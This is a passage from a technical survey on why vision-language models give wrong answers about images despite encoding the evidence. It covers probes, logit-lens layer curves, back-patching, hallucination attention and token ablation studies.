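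| Different object | 59.8 / 50.3 | 31.5 / 32.8 | 31.1 / 30.7 |

On most tasks, the full models did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. A better encoder didn't improve the full model's results. DINOv2 was the best of four encoders on five tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any of them.

These averages don't show which individual errors had evidence behind them, but they do set a minimum. If the readout is right on a fraction $a$ of the questions and the model on a fraction $b$, the readout must be right on at least $a-b$ of the questions that the model gets wrong. As a share of the model's errors, that is

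$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

The minimum is (0.819 − 0.170) / 0.830, or 78%, for DINOv2 and points in the same scene, but only 15% for CLIP and parts with the same function. Some of the readout's correct choices will also be lucky guesses.

Fu and colleagues then applied the readout to the image vectors in the connector and throughout the decoder. The evidence mostly remained, although DINOv2's accuracy on function and art style fell sharply in the decoder's last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) likewise reports that the vectors attention passes on from image positions can be used to match points between pictures, and that the best of these vectors compare well with strong vision encoders.

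Misunderstood questions don't explain much of the gap. Training as many as ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of the task brought only small gains. On most tasks, fine-tuning the decoder raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector.

The comparison favors the encoder because the researchers gave the readout the dots' locations and the rule for comparing them, while the full model had to find the dots and letters itself. The full model may have failed to find the right patches rather than to match them. Either way, the failure came after the encoder, at least where the readout worked well.

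On the function task, the vision encoder itself often failed. CLIP scored 29.5% and SigLIP 24.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there is little reason to blame the decoder for those errors. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern in InternVL, one of three widely used models they tested as a check. When its encoder did poorly on a task, the full model couldn't make up for it.

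### Recognizing, naming and counting objects

*Response Wide Shut?* compares three points in each model by training linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the decoder. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the percentages correct were:

| Task | Encoder | Connector | Decoder output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
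| Counting one to four objects | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

For dog breeds, the encoder's probe was right on at least 86% of the questions the model got wrong. The paper suggests that the decoder had too little training to connect its visual input with breed names, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples were about dog breeds. A version with a 34-billion-parameter decoder scored 49.4%, while the accuracy of its encoder's probe hardly changed.

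*VLMs Need Words* (2026) provides further evidence that names matter. Models did much better on things with names than on things without them, although probes found enough information in both cases. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

The low probe accuracy at the decoder's output, 37.5%, doesn't show that the decoder had lost information about the breed by its middle layers. The probe used an average of the last layer's states, and Fu and colleagues found that some visual information disappears only in that layer. For counting, a language prior may displace a correct count before the model answers.

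Spatial arrangement was the exception, because the probes on the encoder and connector did poorly and the written answers were correct more often than the probes. *Response Wide Shut?* treats this as a reason to build better encoders, but the decoder receives the image only through the vectors that the encoder and connector produce. If the decoder answered better than the probes without relying on the text, those vectors must have contained evidence that the probes missed.

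### Positions of points in a chart

Reading a chart requires exact positions, and errors in this task seem to arise mainly between the encoder and the written answer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on scatter plots with 1 to 16 colored shapes on an 8 × 8 grid. The models had to count the points, locate them, and work out distances, extremes and means. All three always counted a single point correctly, but none ever counted 16 correctly.

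At each layer, the researchers trained 16 linear probes, each predicting the coordinates of one object, such as the red square. The training plots covered every horizontal and every vertical position but only 48 of the 64 combinations. They tested the probes on the other 16, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing locations.

| Model | Listing the coordinates | Probes in the encoder | Probes in the decoder |
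|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 91% on the simplest plots, 20% on crowded ones | 100% | Accuracy rises with depth but stays below the encoder's |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60% at best, 20% on crowded plots | 100% | Accuracy drops sharply and doesn't recover |
| InternVL3 14B | Near-perfect, even on crowded plots | 100% | Accuracy stays fairly high |

The encoders had the right coordinates even when the models gave wrong answers. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better, but not perfectly, when given the correct coordinates as text, so arithmetic was part of their problem but not the main part.

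Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the hand-off from encoder to decoder is the bottleneck. The drop in LLaVA-OneVision's decoder doesn't prove that the positions were lost there. The model still listed some of them correctly, so the decoder may have changed them into a form that a linear probe can't read.

The diagnosis also doesn't apply to every question about charts. Supplying the correct coordinates made answers worse when the questions were about overall patterns, such as correlations, clusters and outliers, in plots with 16 to 128 points. These questions require combining many points, which may be harder to do from a long list of numbers.

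### Nodes and arrows in diagrams

The vision encoder's role is less clear for diagrams, which add relations between objects. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five lettered nodes connected by arrows. The model was right 80.6% of the time about an arrow's color and 81.2% about whether two nodes were connected. But it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when asked which way an arrow pointed (53.9%) or whether a path of several arrows linked two nodes (55.9%).

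Yoshida and colleagues probed each layer and patch separately instead of averaging. In early trials, some probes for the color of node A were almost perfect on certain patches because they detected whatever color was there, whether or not it belonged to node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without node A and training the probes to label the node as missing.

In the encoder, the color and shape of a node became easier to read in deeper layers, mainly from the patches around that node. The number of nodes or arrows could be read from almost every patch in the later layers, including background patches. Accuracy in reading facts about an arrow between two particular nodes stayed close to chance throughout the encoder. These results changed little in the connector or at the image positions in the decoder's layers.

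In the decoder, however, probe accuracy for most facts, including the direction of an arrow, rose sharply at the question tokens that named the relevant nodes. The decoder had apparently combined evidence from several patches once the question had identified those nodes. So the near-chance results in the encoder meant only that no single patch contained the evidence in a linear form, not that the evidence was missing.

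*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studies three models with CLIP encoders. When the researchers reduced how much context each image vector contained, the decoder largely made up for the loss. A weak result for the encoder alone therefore doesn't mean the full model will fail.

Probes could detect arrow direction at the question's tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the model still answered almost at random, which suggests a failure late in the decoder. For longer paths, the probes did only slightly better than chance even at those tokens. The model may never have computed whether the path existed, although the encoder had represented its parts. Yoshida and colleagues report that their findings also hold for flowcharts.

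### Exact counts in 3D objects

Results on 3D objects at first seemed to show a weakness in the encoder. A benchmark published in October 2026 uses objects made of 10 to 15 colored blocks and shows each object from two opposite sides. When asked for the exact number of blocks of each color, people succeeded on 93.3% of the objects, while the best of 16 models succeeded on 7.2%.

The team trained probes on averaged patch vectors from 14 frozen encoders, and trained others on shuffled labels for comparison. The probes trained on the real labels recovered overall quantities, such as the total number of blocks and the number of different colors. But they got all the color counts right for at most 3.5% of objects, which is about as low as the models' own accuracy.

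These probes had only 100 objects to learn from, and averaging the patches had removed much of the layout. The researchers therefore trained new probes on 800 objects and let them give more weight to some patches than to others:

| Model | Probe on the encoder | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.7% | 4.0% |

A probe on the output of Qwen3.5-27B's connector did slightly better still, at 65.0%, so the counts had reached the decoder for most objects. The near-zero results of the first probes were therefore due more to the limits of those probes than to the encoder. Training only the decoder on the same 800 objects raised the model's own accuracy to 68.6%, which also suggests that the errors arise in the decoder.

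The encoder may still be responsible for some errors. Even the better probes missed 38% of objects in one model and 55% in the other. The probes' accuracy was still rising as the training set grew from 200 to 800 objects, so more training data might lower those miss rates. When the researchers drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Hidden faces and the need to combine two views evidently make the task harder, but this test doesn't show which component fails on them.

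### Image changes that leave the answer unmoved

The best evidence for a partial weakness in the encoder comes from a paper that argues for the opposite conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If $p$ is the distribution over the next token, $x$ the original image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred one and $q$ the question, the score is

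$$\text{VSI} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_\sigma,q)\big)$$

A score near zero means that blurring the relevant object made almost no difference. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions scored below 0.05. The same questions tended to score low in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

Zhang took 83 questions that scored below 0.05 in Qwen3-VL-8B and trained linear probes on each model's encoder to tell the blurred images from the originals. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed on only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoders represented the change but the decoders did not use it.

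However, the probes were right 86–91% of the time on control questions whose answers changed with blurring. They made about two to two and a half times as many mistakes on images where blurring left the answers unchanged. The encoders therefore represented the change less clearly for those images, perhaps because the relevant object was small or already indistinct. That would also explain why the same changes tend to have no effect on different models' answers.

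Zhang measures the disconnect as the probe's accuracy minus the share of answers that changed, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so the measure would be 0.50 even if the encoder captured nothing and the answers never changed. Only the 0.16 to 0.21 above that baseline is evidence of a disconnect.

An encoder might also detect a blur without encoding the answer. For example, it might register that the area around a traffic light has lost its sharp edges without having encoded the lamp's color. Many of the unmoved answers were also correct. On a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of the questions in the lowest-scoring fifth. The study supports a mixture of weak evidence and poor use of it, but can't show how much each contributes.

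### Why the studies disagree

Averaging the patches can remove the very fact that a probe is looking for. Suppose each patch vector is the sum of a color direction and a position direction. A picture with red on the left and green on the right has the average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r + p_{\text{left}}) + (g + p_{\text{right}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(g + p_{\text{left}}) + (r + p_{\text{right}})\big]$$

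The right-hand side is the average for the picture with the colors swapped. The two averages are equal, so no probe could use them to distinguish the pictures, although the separate patches contain enough information to do so perfectly. Real encoders mix color and position in more complicated ways, so some of the difference may survive averaging. Still, averaging is a likely reason for the poor spatial results in *Response Wide Shut?* and for the failure of the first probes on 3D objects.

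A linear probe can also miss information that the decoder can use. Suppose a state has one number for each of two lamps, +1 for red and −1 for green, and the probe must determine whether the lamps have the same color. The states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean "yes", while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean "no". No weighted sum with a single threshold separates the two answers, but the product of the two numbers does. A decoder can compute something like that product, so a linear probe is especially likely to miss relations between objects that the decoder can use.

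The choice of layer matters too. Zhang probed the encoder's final layer, where some details from earlier layers may be hard to read. Finding those details in an earlier layer would rule out the encoder as the source of the error only if the connector takes input from that layer. Tartaglini and colleagues report encoder results only for the layers that feed the decoder, so their 100% is more relevant to the model's errors.

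A trained probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns one task from labeled examples. Its success shows that the evidence was available, but the model's training may never have rewarded using it. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem for most tasks by using untrained readouts. But they chose tasks that depend on visual detail and little else, and earlier work had already found that encoders were good at many of them. This selection is likely to produce mostly late failures, so their results don't show how common encoder failures are in everyday use.

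### Likely place of failure by task

The ratings below give more weight to results that hold in several models, and to probes or readouts that keep the patches separate.

| Task | Likely place of failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Color, material or shape of one object | Decoder, for most errors | Fairly strong, from two models |
| Dog breeds | Decoder, probably in connecting what it receives with names | Strong that the encoder separates the breeds; moderate for the cause |
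| Counting a few objects | After the connector | Moderate; simple synthetic pictures |
| Matching points by appearance | Decoder | Strong with DINOv2; weaker with CLIP |
| Matching parts by function | Encoder and decoder | Weak; some encoders are close to chance |
| Left, right, above and below | Unclear | Weak; the encoder probes averaged the patches |
| Coordinates of points in a chart | Between the encoder's output and the written answer | Strong that the encoder has them; moderate for where they are lost |
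| Overall patterns in a chart | Unclear | Weak; correct coordinates made answers worse |
| Direction of an arrow in a diagram | Late in the decoder | Moderate; mainly one model |
| Paths of several arrows | Decoder, which may never work out the path | Weak; probes are barely above chance |
| Exact color counts in 3D objects | Decoder for most objects, possibly the encoder for the rest | Moderate; two models |
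| Answers that ignore a blurred object | Encoder and decoder | Weak; probes detect the blur, not the answer |

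## Finding the layer at which a correct answer is lost

When the visual tokens contain "red" but the model answers "green", the model must have lost the correct answer somewhere between those tokens and the output. To find where, we can follow both words through the decoder, layer by layer, at the position just before the answer.

### Plotting the right and wrong answers

The procedure has four steps:

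1. Pick the two words to follow, which are the correct answer and the answer the model gave.
2. Run the model on the photograph and the question, and save the hidden state at the pre-answer position after every layer.
3. Score all the permitted answers at each layer, with a lens or with a separate probe for each layer.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, plot both words against depth, and mark where the curves cross.

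If $s_l(w)$ is the score of word $w$ after layer $l$ and $C$ is the set of permitted answers, the probability is

$$p_l(w) = \frac{e^{s_l(w)}}{\sum_{c\in C} e^{s_l(c)}}$$

The sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so a comma or a word fragment with a very high score can't push both curves toward zero. With eleven permitted colors, a layer that has no information about the answer should give each color about 9%. If both answers start with the same token, the comparison has to begin at the first token where they differ.

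The table shows invented results for three 32-layer models that all answer "green" for the red traffic light. Each cell gives the percentages for "red" and "green".

| Layer | "Red" never appears | "Green" overtakes "red" | "Red" appears too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 |
| 8 | 9 / 11 | 10 / 11 | 9 / 11 |
| 12 | 9 / 15 | 18 / 14 | 9 / 16 |
| 16 | 8 / 30 | 46 / 21 | 9 / 34 |
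| 20 | 7 / 48 | 61 / 24 | 10 / 52 |
| 24 | 5 / 68 | 38 / 47 | 14 / 63 |
| 28 | 4 / 82 | 14 / 78 | 25 / 61 |
| 32 | 3 / 90 | 6 / 91 | 38 / 55 |

In the model where "green" overtakes "red", the curves cross between layers 20 and 24. The crossing is not necessarily where the model goes most wrong, because it also depends on how far ahead "red" was. With the logit lens, and ignoring normalization, the lead of "red" over "green" changes at each layer by

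$$m_l - m_{l-1} = u^l\cdot(w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{green}})$$

where $m_l$ is the difference between the two scores, $u^l$ is the layer's update, and $w_{\text{red}}$ and $w_{\text{green}}$ are the words' unembedding vectors. The steepest fall therefore shows which layers push hardest toward "green". In the table, the score difference falls by 1.1 from layer 20 to layer 24 and by 1.5 from layer 24 to layer 28, so the strongest push comes after the crossing.

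### What the curves suggest

If "red" never appears, the model may have failed to encode the color, or the color may be present at the visual tokens but never reach the pre-answer position. A test of the visual tokens, such as VELens, can distinguish these cases.

If "green" overtakes "red", the evidence for "red" reached the pre-answer position but another signal outweighed it. The language prior is the likely cause, and repeating the run with a blank picture is a quick check. If "green" rises through the same layers without the photograph, the text alone probably favors it.

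If "red" appears too late, its score is still rising at the final layer. Late evidence does even more harm when a question needs a second step, because the layers that normally perform that step may already have run.

A poor lens can also produce a strange curve, so it makes sense to plot the same curves for red traffic lights that the model gets right. If "red" rises just as late in those cases, the late rise doesn't explain the error.

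### Familiar counts that overtake true ones

Questions about altered pictures of familiar things are a good test of overtaking, because we know in advance which wrong answer the language prior favors. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked "How many legs does this animal have?" about both. In other pairs, the edit changed chess pieces, flags or logos. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary images, but in only 6 of the edited versions. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

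For every decoder layer, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to classify the state at the pre-answer position as a count from 1 to 9, using ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly. They then applied the probes to edited images for which the model had given the familiar count, considering only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. In 49.8% of these failures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version, the true count received more than 50% of the probability at some intermediate layer, but later layers favored the familiar count. The curves for individual images rose and fell more than the invented ones, and one image ended on a number that was neither the true count nor the familiar one.

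These percentages may be somewhat high, since one qualifying layer is enough for a case to count. A useful comparison would be how often some third number passes the same threshold.

The late part of the curves is harder to interpret. The model counted correctly in every training photograph, so a probe could learn to detect either the count in the picture or the answer the model was about to give. In the last layers it may detect only the coming answer, in which case the dominance of the familiar count there shows only that the model is about to make the error. The true count in the middle layers is better evidence, because the model never gave that answer.

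### How much the edit changes the output

A readable count might still have no influence on the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared each edited image with its original. For pair $p$, let $s_{p,l}$ be the probe's score for the true count in the edited image minus its score for the familiar count, and let $t_p$ be the same difference in the model's own output. The edit changes them by

$$u_{p,l} = s_{p,l}^{\text{edited}} - s_{p,l}^{\text{original}}, \qquad M_p = t_p^{\text{edited}} - t_p^{\text{original}}$$

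Suppose adding a third leg to the ostrich raises the probe's difference from −4 to 1, but raises the output's only from −6 to −5.8. The internal change is 5 and the output change is 0.2, so the model represents the extra leg internally, but this barely affects its output.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well the internal change predicted the output change across all 197 pairs. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, an internal change of one standard deviation went with an output change of 0.123 in layers 12–23 and 0.876 in layers 24–35. Rewording the question as a command gave nearly the same value for layers 24–35, 0.909.

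A strong link in the last layers is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its output from those states. The link's weakness in the middle layers is more interesting, but inaccurate probes probably explain part of it. The probes' accuracy rose sharply only after layer 16, and random errors in a measurement make its relation to anything else look weaker.

A more direct test copied the pre-answer state from the run on the edited image into the run on the original image, one layer at a time. Copying the state just before layer 27 moved the output difference by 0.067 toward the edited count, and copying it just after the layer moved it by 0.223. The attention part of layer 27 accounted for nearly all of this increase. Copying the state after the last layer reproduces the entire effect of the edit, which was 0.301, so attention in layer 27 contributed about half of the effect.

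Attention brings in information from other positions, so until layer 27 much of the evidence that could affect the answer was apparently still at the picture or question tokens. The count that the probes detected earlier at the pre-answer position had little effect. However, the later layers in this test still attended to the original picture, which may have counteracted a state copied in earlier. Zhou and colleagues also ran the test only on the 3B model.

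Fine-tuning on such pairs worked better, raising the 3B model's accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. Moving only the fine-tuned middle layers into the original model raised accuracy to 24.3%. Replacing just the last five layers corrected some errors, while others required replacing the last twenty. Even within one model and one type of question, the correct answer doesn't always seem to be lost at the same layer.

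### Picture tokens that resemble text too late

Evidence can also arrive after the layers that need it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models the same tasks as pictures and as text, such as counting the cups in a picture or in a list of words. The models usually did better with text. Gemma-3-12B counted correctly 89.3% of the time with text and 73.4% with pictures, although Pixtral-12B counted better with pictures.

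For each version of a task, the researchers found a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. The text and picture circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. But swapping the parts that processed the question or produced the answer made little difference, whereas swapping the parts that processed the picture and its text equivalent reduced performance to the level of random components. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from how the models process the picture's tokens.

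Nikankin and colleagues compared each visual token with the tokens of the equivalent text at the same layer to see when the visual tokens start to resemble text. The similarity rose slowly with depth, and by the time it was high, much of the information used at later positions had already been transferred there. This suggests a simple test called back-patching, which involves running the model, saving the visual tokens' states from a later layer, and running the model again with those states inserted at an earlier layer.

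Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. The extra processing the picture gets in the second run might help by itself, but back-patching text prompts brought smaller gains in about 79% of comparisons, and back-patching a second time usually lowered accuracy.

The researchers searched many pairs of layers and reported the best pair for each model and task, so some of the gain is probably due to luck. On 3,000 general questions about photographs, the best pairs brought similar gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points. The evidence for late arrival is fairly good, but late arrival explains only about a third of the gap.

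### Facts about a subject that the model recognizes

Back-patching raised scores by only 0.3 to 2.4 points on factual questions about people and landmarks. These questions take two steps. To name the country of the Perito Moreno Glacier from a photograph, a model has to identify the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on such questions and counted only images whose subject the model had named correctly. Eleven were less accurate when given the picture than a text-only comparison was when given the name. The comparison was usually the language model that the developers had built the vision-language model from. Accuracy fell from 30% to 19% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 30% to 28% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it stayed at 40% for Gemma-3-12B.

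One proposed explanation starts with how language models recall facts from text. When the text names the glacier, early feed-forward layers add facts about it to the residual stream at the positions of its name. When LLaVA works from an image, it identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, after these early layers have run. A plot of "Argentina" might then show nothing at any depth, even though the model recognized the glacier. For two-step questions, one should therefore also plot the name of the subject.

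Probe results are consistent with this account. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify 50 kinds of object from the average state of the question's tokens. In three LLaVA-type models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high from the start. However, Venhoff and colleagues probed only the question's tokens. The LLaVA models may have identified the object earlier, at the visual tokens, and transferred that information to the question's tokens only later. Probing the visual tokens would distinguish late recognition from late transfer, which need different fixes.

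The researchers also took the early feed-forward outputs from the text-only model as it processed the subject's name, and inserted them into the LLaVA models. This recovered 35% of the answers that the text-only model got right and LLaVA got wrong, compared with 16% when they chose the positions at random and 13% with back-patching. The missing early outputs are evidently part of the problem. But the researchers chose the positions by estimating which ones would favor the text-only model's answer, and that answer was correct in every test case. This gave the chosen positions an advantage over random ones, so the difference between 35% and 16% probably overstates how much position matters.

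Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered let the early layers process the subject again, this time as a name in the text. Accuracy rose from 36% to 48% for Pixtral-12B and from 28% to 37% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but fell from 19% to 18% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text-only models gained too, usually by less.

How early a model recognizes something seems to matter for sound as well. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) used a method like the logit lens to track sound attributes through three audio-language models. When a model failed to recognize an attribute, information about it generally decreased with depth. Models were also more accurate when they resolved the attribute at an earlier layer. This is a correlation, and clear recordings might lead to both early recognition and correct answers. The models relied heavily on returning to the audio input, rather than gathering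 information at the words that mentioned the attribute, so a plot made only at those words could miss that information.

### Objects that are not in the picture

When a model describes a fire hydrant that isn't there, no single correct word competes with "hydrant", so there is no curve for a correct answer to plot alongside the one for "hydrant". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, instead measured how much the model attended to the picture as it produced each object's name. They compared 4,397 real and 1,842 invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 2,000 photographs.

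Their visual attention ratio adds up the attention weights $A_i$ that one head gives to the $n$ visual tokens:

$$\text{VAR}^{(l,h)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i^{(l,h)}$$

Here $l$ is the layer, numbered from 0, and $h$ is the head. The ratio was high in layers 5 to 26, which the researchers divided into two stages. In layers 5 to 18, the object's position collects visual information, but the logit lens gives words unrelated to the patches. In layers 19 to 26, the words match the patches, and the attention parts contribute more to the correct prediction. The boundary between the stages is doubtful because it depends partly on the logit lens, which works poorly on visual tokens in early layers. Another lens might have found readable content in the patches before layer 19.

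In layers 5–18, the model attended less to the image when naming invented objects than when naming real ones. The share of attention on the image, averaged over heads and summed over these 14 layers, was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for invented ones, or about 12% and 9% per layer. This sum distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. If invented objects tend to come later in a description, some of the difference may arise simply because attention is by then spread over more text.

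Attention maps suggested another difference. For a real bus, different heads attended to parts of the bus, while for invented people, they attended to several unrelated objects. Jiang and colleagues think this mixes information from different objects, which later layers then misinterpret as something new. They designed a correction that favors the patches on which heads agree. If $S_i^{(l,h)}$ is a head's match score for visual token $i$ before the softmax, the correction adds the average size of all $H$ heads' scores:

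$$S_i^{(l,h)} \leftarrow S_i^{(l,h)} + \frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\big|S_i^{(l,k)}\big|$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ in layers 5–18, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%, while a combined measure of accuracy and completeness hardly changed (76.7 to 76.1). Raising the strength slightly, to $\alpha = 0.6$, almost eliminated invented objects but reduced the combined measure to 49.3.

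The same correction in layers 19–26 or 27–31 didn't help, but in layers 0–4 it reduced the share to 31.0%. This is better evidence than the attention ratios that the error begins early, because it shows what happens when the processing changes. It doesn't single out layers 5–18 very clearly, since correcting layers 0–4 gave much of the same benefit.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from combining heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a simpler method that boosts each head's visual attention separately did almost as well as combining them (26.6% against 25.0%, where lower is better). In Shikra, combining heads made a large difference (23.8%, against 45.8% for the simpler method). And because the formula ignores the sign of the scores, a patch that every head scores very negatively also gets a large boost, which doesn't fit the idea of favoring agreement.

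### Assigning roles to layers by rewording the question

To learn what kind of processing happens at each depth, we can also change the question and see which layers' states change. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to recognize dog breeds from the state at the pre-answer position. During training, every photograph came with the same question, which asked whether it showed an animal and required a yes or no. They then tested the probes on new photographs with three kinds of change to the question:

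| Change | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "image" becomes "picture" | Find where the state depends on the exact words |
| Meaning | "animal" becomes "plane", so the answer is no | Find where the state depends on the content of the decision |
| Answer format | "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | Separate the decision from the word that expresses it |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the changes all had little effect on the probes in layers 1–4. Changing the wording lowered accuracy in the next layers, in one case by about 40% at layer 13. With the new answer format, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell. Yu and Lee conclude that layers 1–4 perform visual grounding (encoding the picture), layers 5–11 combine the picture with the wording, layers 12–15 form the decision, and layers from 16 onward prepare the answer's format.

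The format test is clever because it changes the output while keeping the correct decision the same. But the data don't fully support the names of the stages. The probes detect breeds, which have nothing to do with the yes-or-no answer, and a drop in their accuracy shows only that the state moved in a direction that makes them misclassify. Stable results in layers 1–4 might simply mean that little information of any kind has reached the pre-answer position yet.

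Other experiments on the same model conflict with these roles. Neo and colleagues found that cutting the links from an object's visual tokens to the last position in layers 15–24 lowered accuracy. Those links should hardly matter if layers from 16 onward only prepare the format. The results probably disagree because the tasks were different. Deciding whether a photograph of a dog shows an animal is easy, so the model may finish early, but it may need to use the image again to answer a question about a particular object. A layer's role can therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

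### Why layer numbers don't transfer between models

These are the layers that the studies found for similar events in different models, in each study's own numbering:

| Event | Layers |
|---|---|
| Changes in the picture become strongly linked to the answer | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: 25 of 36; Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 16 of 28; LLaVA-1.6-7B: 24 of 32 |
| An object's position collects visual information | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 5–18; Shikra-7B: 3–13; MiniGPT-4-7B: 3–14 |
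| The model forms a yes-or-no decision | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 12–15; Qwen2-VL-7B: 10–20 |
| Back-patching helps counting most | Qwen2-VL-7B: from 20 to 15; Pixtral-12B: from 28 to 23; Gemma-3-12B: from 36 to 5 |

The layer at which the strong link begins varies between models, even when expressed as a fraction of total depth. Zhou and colleagues found that the link began 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 59% of the way through the 7B version, and 77% of the way through LLaVA-1.6-7B. As the two Qwen models show, the starting point can differ even between sizes within the same family.

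The language model that developers start from probably affects which layers handle each stage. Yu and Lee found the same stages in the same order in all three models they tested. The stages covered similar layers in LLaVA-1.5 and a newer LLaVA built on LLaMA-3, two models whose decoders have much the same architecture. Qwen2-VL used fewer layers for visual grounding and more for forming the decision, but it also differs in its training and in how it divides pictures into tokens, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. The amount of training on pictures seems to matter too, and Venhoff and colleagues suggest it is why Qwen2.5-VL-7B identifies objects in earlier layers than the LLaVA models do.

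Some differences between published layer numbers come from researchers' choices. Jiang and colleagues admit that their choice of boundaries is somewhat subjective, and a paper that numbers layers from 0 calls the 28th layer "layer 27". A published layer number is therefore only a starting point for a new model. For the red light, the layer to find is the first one where the failed cases differ from those the same model gets right.

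## Confirming the location of an error by intervention

Plotting "red" and "green" against depth can suggest where the model lost the right answer, but the plot is based only on observation. To confirm that something at a certain layer causes the error, we have to change it and see how the answer changes. Researchers mostly do this by overwriting tokens with uninformative vectors (ablation), cutting attention links between positions (attention blocking), or copying in states from another run (patching).

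### Readable facts that go unused, and the reverse

Only some directions in a state affect later layers. Suppose the second number in a state is 1 for a red lamp and 0 for a green one. A probe will easily find this number, but the number can't affect the answer if every later layer multiplies it by zero.

Neo and colleagues found that, for a photograph of apples, the logit lens gave numbers, possibly a count, at tokens covering the background. Ablating those tokens didn't change LLaVA's description. The numbers reappeared in the lens afterward, so the decoder had probably produced them there using information from other tokens.

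Adding a vector to a model's state can also steer it toward the right answer when the logit lens can't find that answer, at least in text-only models. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) gave six models 12 small tasks, such as finding a word's antonym or a country's capital. Nadaf averaged the last token's state over 15 prompts with correct examples, subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples, and added the difference to the model's state on new prompts. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, this vector brought accuracy above 10%, although the logit lens ranked the right answer in its top ten for no more than 10% of prompts at any layer. A small neural network trained as a probe could read the answer in five of these ten cases, but nothing Nadaf tried could read it in the other five.

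The vectors probably encode the task rather than its answer. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of words. They also worked best when added at layers 2–8, while answers became readable only at layers 28–32. One weakness is that the main lens readings came from runs without the vector, in which the model may not have been working out the answer. But in the Llama and Gemma models, adding the vector hardly changed the readings for these tasks.

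A vision-language model might likewise represent "report the color of the lamp" in a form that no lens detects. If it instead represented "report the color of the car", the curves for "red" and "green" would show the wrong answer rising without showing why.

### Ablating an object's tokens

For the traffic light, ablation works like this:

1. Choose the visual tokens that should contain the evidence, such as those covering the lamp.
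2. Replace each one with an uninformative vector, such as the average visual token over many photographs.
3. Run the model and record whether the answer, or its score, changes.
4. Repeat with the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the picture.

Neo and colleagues took their average over 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They preferred it to a vector of zeros because it keeps roughly the usual length of a visual token. They used photographs in which the object covered about 2–4% of the picture, and they counted how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong:

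| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and immediate neighbors (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and neighbors up to two away (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Tokens with the largest estimated influence (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The random tokens are the basic control, and they rule out that any damage of this size would make the answer wrong. The tokens with the largest estimated influence are a harder test, because an attribution method had identified them as important for answering "yes". Damaging the tokens for the object and its immediate neighbors still affected the answer more.

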